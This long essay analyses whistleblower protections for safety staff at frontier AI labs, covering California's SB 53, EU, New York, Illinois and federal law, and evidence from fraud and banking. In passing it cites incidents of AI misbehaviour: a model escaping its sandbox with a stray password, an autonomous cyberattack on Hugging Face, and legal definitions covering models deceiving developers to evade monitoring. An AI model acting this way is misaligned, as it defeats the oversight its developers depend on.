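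A count of launches that changed because of a report would be better still. If a lab showed that a junior researcher's concern had delayed a release by three weeks, outsiders would know that at least one warning had reached the people who decide on releases and affected their decision. A lab would have some reason to publish such a case, so its absence from the public record is mildly discouraging. But a lab might also hold back because the details could reveal a weakness in the model or identify the researcher.

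Most of the evidence so far on how staff see these channels comes from AIWI's interviews and an anonymous survey. Many of the current and former insiders it interviewed didn't know about their company's whistleblowing system or didn't understand it. One survey respondent expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned when an employee took training on how to report concerns, which would put off the people who needed it.

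AIWI doesn't say what share of its interviewees felt this way, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity probably trust their employers less than their colleagues do. Still, a policy can't protect employees who have never heard of it, and a lab could use a short anonymous survey to check whether its staff know about its policy. The Future of Life Institute suggests that labs aim for at least 70% of staff to agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

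Until such figures appear, outsiders mostly learn how well a channel works when it fails, as when OpenAI admitted weaknesses in how it escalated the early signs of the Hugging Face attack. AIWI advises insiders at every lab, including OpenAI, to see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern.

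## What the law protects

Many whistleblower statutes protect only people who report illegal conduct. But a lab can usually release a model that its own safety lead considers dangerous without breaking the law, because lawmakers have set few limits on what a model may be able to do.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law to a government agency or a superior. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it doesn't cover employees who report a serious danger to the public that breaks no law. If a researcher had told a state agency in 2024 that an unreleased model could help someone make a virus, section 1102.5 would have protected them only if they reasonably believed a law was being broken.

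### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

Former OpenAI employees had another reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million.

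Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI similar powers. He may have signed them without reading them closely. The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because the company had no reason to take equity from former employees who stayed quiet. OpenAI soon dropped the threat to vested equity and released former employees from the ban on criticism, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

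In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that ban criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism by their staff.

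The signatories also asked companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. This was the hardest request for companies to accept, because each employee would decide when the channels had failed, and a rival might learn something useful. The signatories agreed that employees should avoid revealing more than necessary.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the SEC. They alleged that its agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive SEC whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule, which also applies to private companies, forbids anyone to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency or to obstruct them in doing so. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected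 employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the terms banning criticism.

The whistleblowers were worried about AI, but the law they could use protects investors. If the SEC had fully agreed with their complaint, it could have punished OpenAI for the contracts, but it had no power to decide whether a model was safe to release.

### Who can report what under California's SB 53

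California partly closed the gap with SB 53, which came into force in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. In January the Institute for Law & AI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing threshold. Other labs have probably passed it since.

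The law gives the strongest protection to a "covered employee", which the text published by FindLaw defines as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and thefts of model weights that lead to injury or loss of property. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

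Most safety leads would qualify for the law's whistleblower protections. So would most security leads, at least on a broad reading, because protecting model weights is part of their job. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a court could limit the protections to the few people who work directly on catastrophic risk. A product policy lead such as Ryan Beiermeister would have a weaker claim. Contractors are not covered, although labs often use them to test models. Legislators removed them from the bill's protections before it passed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

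A covered employee can report a danger even when no law has been broken, but only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

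The researcher whose model used a stray password would find this difficult. Her model arguably escaped its developer's control, but it reached one computer in one run, which is far less serious than fifty deaths. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring would have had a similar problem. The later attack on Hugging Face was an autonomous cyberattack, but there are no reports of deaths or of damage on that scale, so the employees would have needed good reason to fear something much worse.

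The Institute for Law & AI also criticises the threshold, pointing out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, nor would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count either, however large. Few employees can quantify a new kind of risk, so some may be unsure whether the law protects them and stay quiet.

The employee can also report a breach of SB 53 itself, which may be more useful. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer that breaks a promise in its framework therefore breaks the law. If the lab promised in its framework to investigate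 every escape from a sandbox and nobody investigated the password run, the researcher can report a violation without having to predict any deaths. Employees who are not "covered" can report such a violation too, under the older section 1102.5.

However, this gives labs a reason to promise less. A vague framework is hard to violate, so it leaves employees with little to report. SB 53 does require a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a lab weakens its commitments.

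Nobody outside government can yet say how often employees use the law, because their reports are exempt from California's public records act. From 1 January 2027, the state's attorney general must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. This could be the first regular count of safety warnings from inside the labs, though it will leave out reports that employees made only to their own companies.

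The attorney general's power to act on a report is less clear. The Institute for Law & AI notes that he has no clear mandate to step in when a company has created a danger but broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

### The anonymous channel and the board

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide a reasonable internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation and response, according to the text published by FindLaw. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

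This gives covered employees at OpenAI a timetable, which the company's own policy on safety concerns lacks. The quarterly rule may matter more, because SB 53 seems to entitle directors to see the reports themselves, even when a manager might prefer to give them a reassuring summary.

Under SB 53, an employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, which is a stricter test. Someone who sincerely misreads a test result could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her manager identified and punished her. The Institute for Law & AI adds that SB 53 doesn't explicitly prohibit companies from trying to find out who sent a report.

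### A dismissal three weeks after a warning

Suppose a safety lead in San Francisco emails her boss on 2 March about a model due out in April. In tests, the model has given expert-level help with growing a dangerous virus, and the filter meant to block such requests misses a third of them. On 23 March the company dismisses her, saying she managed her team badly.

If she sues under SB 53, she first has to show that the law covers her email. Her job is to assess these risks, her boss has authority over her, and the test results give her reasonable cause for concern. The company might argue that she isn't protected because giving warnings was part of her job. Section 1102.5 rules out that argument by explicitly protecting disclosures even when they are part of someone's duties. SB 53 doesn't include that protection explicitly, but the people it covers are by definition responsible for these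 risks, so a court would have little reason to exclude the warnings they give at work.

Next, she must prove that the email was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard), though it doesn't have to be the main one. The three-week gap helps her, but not much if she sends a blunt email every month. A message from her boss to human resources on 4 March, asking how soon they could replace her, would help much more.

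She doesn't have to prove that the complaint about her management was a pretext. The California Supreme Court settled this in 2022, in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*, for the older law, which uses the same test. Even if her management was poor and the company cared about it, she wins this step if the email also played a part.

The burden of proof then moves to the company, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. Suppose it produces two complaints from her staff, both from January, and her boss testifies that he had decided to dismiss her in February. The jurors find him fairly believable and think there is a 60% chance that she would have lost her job without the email.

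California courts describe clear and convincing evidence as showing that something is highly probable. They don't give a percentage, but this example assumes 75%. The jurors' 60% falls short of that, so the safety lead wins. If she had instead had to prove that she would have kept her job without the email, the same jurors would have put the chance at 40%, and she would have lost.

So the rule changes the result when jurors think the company's story is between 50% and 75% likely to be true. Many disputes over safety leads may well fall in that range, because the company often has a plausible reason for replacing the lead, but the timing is often suspicious.

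Documents from before the warning could easily reverse the outcome. The company would probably win if it had a memo of 20 February recommending her dismissal, and it might also win if records showed that it had dismissed other managers after two similar complaints. Notes about her failings that her boss wrote on 10 March would help it much less.

A verdict for the lead would show that her warning probably contributed to her dismissal. Outsiders shouldn't infer that she would otherwise have kept her job, because these jurors thought she probably wouldn't have. But the lab would still have held a safety warning against the person who gave it, which is a failure of governance even if she was a bad manager.

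### Talking to an outside evaluator

A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are not on this list, and Section 1102.5 doesn't include them either, because they are not public bodies. A report to a US government evaluator might be protected, since the evaluator would probably count as a federal authority. Britain's AI Security Institute would not count as one.

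This seriously weakens the researchers' position in the autumn 2026 dispute at OpenAI. If Tomek Korbak told METR about a catastrophic risk, SB 53 wouldn't protect that conversation, even though OpenAI had invited METR into the building. The law could protect him if he had raised the same concern with his manager. OpenAI could then still enforce a fair rule about outside contacts, but it couldn't lawfully use that rule as a pretext for punishing him for the internal warning.

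Evaluators are among the few outsiders who could tell whether a technical warning makes sense, but there is a case for not protecting what employees tell them. They have no public duties, some compete for contracts from the labs, and an employee who could tell them anything might expose trade secrets without much accountability. Legislators could still have protected conversations with evaluators whom the company had invited in, at least on the subjects it had asked them to examine.

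SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect employees who go to a reporter or publish a warning, even when the danger is imminent. It may not protect those who go to members of Congress either, because it doesn't define "federal authority". OpenAI's policy lists Congress among the authorities that staff can approach, but an employee can't necessarily enforce a company policy in court.

### European law since August 2026

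The European Union's Whistleblower Directive dates from 2019, and each member state had to write it into national law. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the directive to people who report breaches of the act, in a clause reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. That protection began on 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The EU's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the act the same day, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

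The directive protects far more people than SB 53 does. In a guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch say it covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants, shareholders, members of management bodies and former workers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Koch founded AIWI, so he has an interest in people using the law.

The directive still covers only breaches of EU law, but the AI Act makes more things illegal, so the directive protects more reports. For example, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must protect them with adequate cybersecurity, so an employee could report weak security as a breach without having to predict a catastrophe. This would be especially useful to a security lead. It is less certain that the directive covers risks from a model that a lab uses only internally, a category that would include the stray password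 and the Hugging Face attack.

If the dismissed safety lead had worked in Paris on a French contract and had reported a breach of the AI Act, she would have to show that she made the report and then suffered harm. Her employer would have to prove that her dismissal was unrelated to the report, so she wouldn't need to prove that it was a contributing factor. She could have reported to a public authority without going to her employer first. She could also have gone public if nobody had dealt with the problem properly within three months, or immediately if there was an imminent danger to the public.

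National laws may not yet meet the directive's standards. Koivula and Koch, writing before August, noted that the European Commission had not confirmed that every member state's law did so, and that Ireland had not yet named an authority to receive reports about AI. Several American AI companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. The directive also leaves some national rules in place, including those on classified information and the confidentiality of legal advice (European Union, 2024).

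The AI Office has its own online tool for receiving reports. It opened in November 2025, about nine months before the legal protection began, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. They aim to report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

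That description doesn't limit the tool to people in Europe, so a researcher in San Francisco could apparently use it to tell the AI Office about a model on sale in France. But the directive protects people whose working relationship falls under EU law, and hers doesn't. SB 53 doesn't include the AI Office among the authorities it names. She would be relying on her anonymity, because she might have no protection in Europe or the United States if her employer found out.

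### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but has no whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An earlier version included some, Whistleblower Network News reported in 2025 in *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*.

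New York's general whistleblower law partly makes up for the omission, because it is stronger than California's. It covers former employees and independent contractors, according to JD Supra's *Q. As a New York employer, what do I need to know*. It also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even when no law has been broken, and the Institute for Law & AI says that serious harm to a single person is enough. A safety lead in Manhattan may therefore sometimes be better protected than one in San Francisco, although only California has whistleblower rules for AI already in force.

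Illinois combines the two approaches. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly copies California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors as improvements on California's approach, but California's SB 53 also requires all three.

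The Illinois act leaves out some of the most useful protections. It doesn't shift the burden of proof to the employer, provide for legal fees or injunctions, or give employees a right to sue under it. Instead, legislators amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against people who report breaches of the new law, so an employee can challenge a dismissal under the older act. Like New York's, the older act covers substantial and specific dangers to the public, with no minimum number of deaths.

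The Whistleblower Act might also protect someone who talks to an outside evaluator. It covers disclosures to a "supervisor in an organization that has a contractual relationship with the employer", if that supervisor makes the employer aware of them. An employee in Illinois who warned a manager at Apollo while Apollo was under contract to her lab might qualify if Apollo then told the lab. The wording is awkward, and a court might decide that legislators had staffing agencies and subcontractors in mind. The act also lists board members among the people an employee can approach, so it would clearly cover a memo like Leopold Aschenbrenner's if he had worked in Illinois. Under SB 53, he would have had to argue that a single director counts as someone with authority over him.

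Few employees of the frontier labs are likely to work in Illinois. For employees elsewhere, the act's most useful provision may be the independent audit that large developers must undergo every year from 2028. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including how it appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible for carrying out its safety framework. The company must publish the auditor's report with only limited redactions. If a lab had moved its head of preparedness to another job and divided up the post, an auditor would have good reason to ask who could now object to a launch. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, so a cautious auditor might say very little about the change.

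### Federal law

Two federal laws protect corporate whistleblowers, but Congress wrote both with investors in mind. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of companies with publicly traded securities who report fraud against shareholders and certain related offences. It covers internal reports and uses much the same burden of proof as SB 53. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that employees suing under the act don't have to prove their employer intended to retaliate.

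A safety lead at Google or Meta could try to use Sarbanes-Oxley if the company had told investors that a model was safe when its own tests showed otherwise. If the company had told investors nothing about the model, a warning that it could hurt people wouldn't be protected. A judge first dismissed Attaullah Baig's suit against Meta for a similar reason. OpenAI, which put off its stock-market listing, was still not covered by the act in November 2026. Its employees will gain this protection if it lists its shares.

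The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money, including double back pay and a share of any large penalty the SEC collects. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that the Act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers had complained only to senior management before his employer fired him, and he lost. A safety lead who raised a problem only internally, as her company asked, would also lack the Act's protection.

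Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 to fill this gap, with support from both parties. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, who wouldn't have to prove that the company broke a law. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) says the bill covers failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. That summary mentions no minimum of fifty deaths, so the bill would be much easier for the researcher with the stray password to use.

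The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would let an employee complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court if the department didn't act, according to Congress.wiki. An employee who won could get her job back and double back pay. Companies couldn't make staff sign these rights away, which would rule out contracts like OpenAI's old exit agreements.

The bill has made no visible progress. It went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee on the day it was introduced, according to the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) record. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows it was still there in July 2026. Supporters have pressed the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that back the bill. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before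 the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### What a successful claim can restore

Money is the easiest thing for a court to give back. Under SB 53, an employee who wins her case can recover legal fees as well as damages. New York's general whistleblower law allows front pay (pay for the period after the judgment), punitive damages and a jury trial, according to Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments*. But much of a lead's pay at a lab may be unvested equity, and lawyers can argue for years over what it would have been worth.

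A fine for retaliation will hardly deter a lab. California's labor commissioner can impose up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, slightly less than a week's pay at the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. OpenAI could pay up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework. A lawsuit might deter a lab more, mainly because its internal messages could become public. But that depends on the employee's contract, because SB 53 doesn't expressly stop a company from sending the dispute to private arbitration.

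Courts can also order a company to reinstate an employee. A trial usually comes too late to affect a launch, but SB 53 lets the employee ask for a temporary order first. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The order stays in force if the company appeals. In principle, the lead dismissed on 23 March could have been back at work before the model came out in April.

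Her return would be uncomfortable, because a judge can restore her title and salary but can't make her boss invite her to the meetings where people settle things informally. If the company has already given her work to three other people, there may be little of her job left to return to. No court order under the whistleblower section would delay the model.

Retaliation is hardest to prove when it takes the form of a quiet reassignment. The company could instead have kept the lead on the same salary on 23 March and asked her to study the long-term effects of AI, while a research executive took over her team. In California, she would first have had to convince the court that moving to an interesting job at full pay had harmed her. SB 53 forbids a company to retaliate but doesn't define retaliation, while the EU directive expressly includes demotion and the transfer of duties.

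The company would also find a reorganisation easier to defend than a dismissal for bad management, which would require it to produce complaints that her lawyers could check. It would need only a sensible plan, which executives at a growing lab nearly always have. If they had already circulated the plan in February, it might well count as clear and convincing evidence that she would have lost her team anyway. Since the company moved several other people at the same time, it could also say that it hadn't singled her out.

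She would also have little to gain from suing. She has lost no wages, so she could not recover back pay, and she would be taking her current employer to court while her equity was still vesting. Most people in her place would probably take the new job. Their cases would never reach a judge, and outsiders would see only a positive announcement about the new role.

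## What studies and rules from other industries show

Researchers have measured things in other industries that nobody has measured at the labs, such as how often people lose their jobs after raising concerns and whether companies that hear more concerns do better. Most of this research is about fraud or bank losses, where people can usually agree afterwards on what went wrong, whereas nobody may ever find out whether a warning about an AI model was right.

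Some industries also have rules about removing people in oversight roles. Those rules would matter most where whistleblower law is weakest, such as when a lead keeps her salary but loses her team.

### What happened to people who exposed frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) tried to identify who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, kept those against companies with at least $750 million in assets, and excluded cases that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. Their searches returned about 800 news articles per case.

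In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these frauds, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%.

In 82% of the cases where the employee's name is known, the employee claimed to have lost the job, quit under pressure or ended up with very different duties. The figure rests on only 17 varied cases, so it is a poor estimate of the chance that someone who speaks up will suffer. One case is Carl Vogel, who resigned as chief executive of ICG soon after forcing the company to reveal its problems and was running another company within a year. Another is Weston Smith, a HealthSouth executive who was sentenced to prison. But the 82% leaves out William Kerley, the finance chief of JDN Realty, who sued for wrongful dismissal and won $2.3 million.

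The sample also leaves out warnings that worked. If an accountant tells her boss about false invoices and the boss corrects them, no scandal or lawsuit follows. The sample can also leave out famous warnings, since the researchers credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, whom the press called its whistleblower. A safety lead whose objection quietly delays a launch would be missing from such a sample too, so the 82% probably overstates the danger of raising a concern inside a lab. But the sample is also biased in the other direction, because employees who expected the worst punishment may never have spoken up.

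The results for auditors are more useful for thinking about safety leads, because finding problems is an auditor's job and the study has a comparison group. Sixteen auditors exposed a client's fraud, and eight of them lost that client within the year or soon after. When someone else outside management exposed the fraud, about 15% of auditors lost the client. The usual rate at large companies was 5%. If the true rate for the sixteen had been 15%, the probability of eight or more losing the client would have been about one in a thousand.

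So auditors seem to have lost clients because they exposed the fraud, and not only because of the upheaval that any fraud causes. Some of these companies may not have been taking revenge, since an auditor and a client may be unable to work together after such a discovery. The labs have too few safety and security leads for a similar comparison.

Dyck and colleagues also looked at what makes employees come forward. In healthcare, where someone who exposes fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers found no sign that the job protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made any difference, although their data covered only about two years after it passed. California's SB 53 also protects employees without offering them a reward, so it may not bring many new warnings out of the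 labs.

### Surveys of retaliation

Surveys can reach people whose cases never made the news. In a 2011 survey of US workers, summarised by CFA Institute, 45% had seen wrongdoing at work, and 65% of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 22% said they suffered retaliation. Among witnesses who did not report it, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

Out of every 1,000 workers, then, about 64 said they had been punished and about 72 had kept quiet at least partly out of fear, so counting only the retaliation would miss the larger group.

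The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, the nonprofit that continued these surveys, put the US retaliation rate at 79% for 2020, more than three times the rate nine years earlier. Actual retaliation probably did not increase that much. Changes in who answered and in what they counted as retaliation may explain much of the rise. Older research cited in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) found rates between 6% and 38%.

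The rates in these surveys vary too widely to apply to a safety lead. The surveys also cover every kind of wrongdoing, and the punishments range from being shunned to being dismissed.

### Whether internal reports prevent trouble

Companies may see a busy hotline as a sign that something is wrong. Stubben and Welch tested this in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), using nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX, whose software Anthropic also uses for anonymous reports.

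Companies with the busiest hotlines later faced fewer lawsuits and fines, and the amounts were smaller, which suggests that many reports don't necessarily mean many problems. In a summary of an earlier draft, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a one standard deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and a 20.4% lower total cost of settlements. That increase is roughly the gap between an average company and one with a busier hotline than five-sixths of the others.

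This is a correlation, and it could have other explanations. A company that urges its staff to use the hotline may also train its managers better, and that alone could reduce lawsuits. More than half the reports were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, while workplace safety made up 8% and accounting less than 1%. Dealing with a harassment complaint early may well prevent a lawsuit, but that is weak evidence that reporting a model's escape from its sandbox would prevent an accident.

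The study is still a reason not to hold a high count of safety reports against a lab. But *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) warns that these systems can create a false impression of compliance in a company where misconduct is common. This laboratory study tested them when the punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as it says is usual in practice.

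### Risk officers before the financial crisis

Banks offer the closest parallel for how much power a safety lead should have. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored the risk departments of 72 US banking groups, which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. A bank scored higher if it had an officer in charge of company-wide risk, if that officer was important within the bank, and if its directors oversaw risk well.

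They then measured each bank's "tail risk", the average loss on its shares over their worst 5% of trading days each year, about 12 or 13 days. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. These banks also had fewer bad loans and better profits. In a 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli had found that banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the crisis.

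In ordinary years, higher scores were not associated with better share returns. A chief executive watching the share price in 2005 could easily have seen a strong risk officer as an expense. An AI executive whose models have never caused a disaster may see a safety lead the same way.

The risk officers may not have caused the difference. A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, and it would have come through the crisis well even if the officer had done nothing. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, and concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole result. They admit that the officer's effect is very hard to separate from the bank's own caution.

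They also found that banks with heavy losses in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk departments over the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. A crisis doesn't necessarily make a company listen to its risk staff, which is a reason to check whether OpenAI's safety staff still have the power to hold up work after memories of the Hugging Face attack fade.

A law can require a company to have a risk officer without ensuring that anyone listens to that officer. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the chief risk officer of a large US bank should report to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, raises the possibility that banks comply but treat the requirement as a nuisance.

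Someone could score the labs in a similar way, by whether the safety lead is one of the top executives and can reach the board alone. But there are only a handful of labs, and there is no measure like a daily share price to show how much risk each one is taking.

### Protecting people who report, in an experiment

Mechtenberg and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 648 people, nearly all of them students in Hamburg. This let them observe how many warnings were false and how much wrongdoing nobody found, which field studies can't show.

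Each group of four participants in the experiment had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a passive third party. The employer could gain 50 points by harming the third party. The employee saw what the employer had done and could ask the prosecutor to investigate. If the prosecutor found harm, the employer paid a fine of 60. The employer could then dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage of 40. Employers earned more by keeping employees who performed well and replacing those who performed poorly.

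Some groups played without any protection. In others, an employee who made a report could not lose the job.

| What happened | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Good performers reported real harm | 64% | 89% |
| Poor performers reported real harm | 76% | 97% |
| Good performers made a baseless report | 14% | 38% |
| Poor performers made a baseless report | 23% | 81% |
| Prosecutors investigated a report | 93% | 65% |
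| Harm that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protecting whistleblowers led to more true reports but also many more baseless ones, especially from poor performers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Prosecutors responded by ignoring more reports, so protection did not improve the detection of wrongdoing.

In another version, the employee got protection only if an investigation confirmed the harm. Baseless reports became rare, but prosecutors investigated only 79% of reports. They seem to have distrusted protected employees more than the facts justified. An executive might similarly discount a warning from a safety lead who can't be dismissed.

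The experiment also isolated retaliation unusually well. When whistleblowers had no protection, employers dismissed 30% of the good performers who made a report and 1% of those who didn't, even though each dismissal cost them money. Among poor performers, employers dismissed 99% of those who reported and 97% of those who didn't, so any retaliation against them would have been almost impossible to detect. Figure, Meta and Twitter all said that the leads they dismissed had performed poorly, so an outsider needs to know whether that was true before inferring much from the timing of the dismissals.

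The students were playing for a few euros and lost nothing by making a false report. A lead who invents a danger at an AI lab risks her reputation, and SB 53 protects her only if she has reasonable cause. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect baseless reports to be less common outside the experiment for similar reasons, but nobody knows how much less common.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

Unlike these studies, the case of Paul Moore traces one removal from the warning to an official inquiry. Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, the British bank formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland.

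Moore says he told the board in 2004 that the bank was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him late that year. Jo Dawson, who came from the sales side, took the top risk job in the reorganised department. Moore brought a whistleblowing claim, and the bank settled it in 2005 on terms that kept him quiet.

HBOS had asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate Moore's allegations. KPMG concluded that the evidence did not support them and that the changes to the risk department were appropriate. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the bank's regulator, accepted the report. Moore objected that KPMG could hardly be independent, because it was also the bank's auditor. The FSA was also worried at the time about whether the bank's controls were keeping up with its sales.

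HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008, and Lloyds TSB took it over with government support. Moore first spoke publicly in February 2009, when he gave evidence to a parliamentary committee. Crosby, who had become deputy chairman of the FSA, resigned that week but denied the allegations.

In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported on why HBOS had failed. It found that the risk department had lower status than the divisions that made the money, and that successive group risk directors lacked experience of risk work and knew their best chances of promotion were elsewhere in the bank. In 2015 the regulators' own report blamed the board and executives for pursuing growth without enough attention to risk, and criticised the Financial Services Authority's supervision.

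These findings support Moore's general view of the bank, but they don't show why Crosby dismissed him. They also don't fully confirm his warning, because his work was largely about how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, while much of the damage came from bad corporate loans and reliance on short-term borrowing. If an AI model causes a disaster two years after a lab removes its safety lead, people will probably say the lead was right, but they should check whether the lead had warned about that danger or a different one.

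The findings about the risk directors matter more. HBOS could have had good reasons for dismissing Moore and still have been badly governed, because after dismissing him it filled the top risk job with people who were poorly placed to challenge anyone. An outsider could have noticed this in 2005 by looking at who got the job. The commission's explanation came eight years later and depended on an inquiry that could call witnesses and examine the bank's papers.

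### Rules that protect the post

Whistleblower laws protect people who have raised concerns, but other rules protect whoever holds a particular post, even if that person has never raised one.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for bank regulators, says in its 2015 corporate governance principles that a bank's board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer. If the bank removes the officer, it should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The officer should have direct access to the board and should not be responsible for any part of the business that earns revenue. The principles are not law, and national regulators decide how to apply them.

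A bank that put one executive in charge of both lending and risk would go against the Basel principles. At OpenAI, Mia Glaese oversees both research and safety, which raises a similar worry about a manager checking her own work, although research, unlike lending, doesn't sell anything directly.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects data protection officers, who check that an organisation handles personal data lawfully. The organisation must not tell the officer how to do that job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it, and the officer reports to the highest level of management. AI companies that handle Europeans' data on a large scale must already have such an officer. A lab could therefore be free to remove the person who looks for catastrophic risks, even though it cannot legally dismiss its data protection officer for doing the job.

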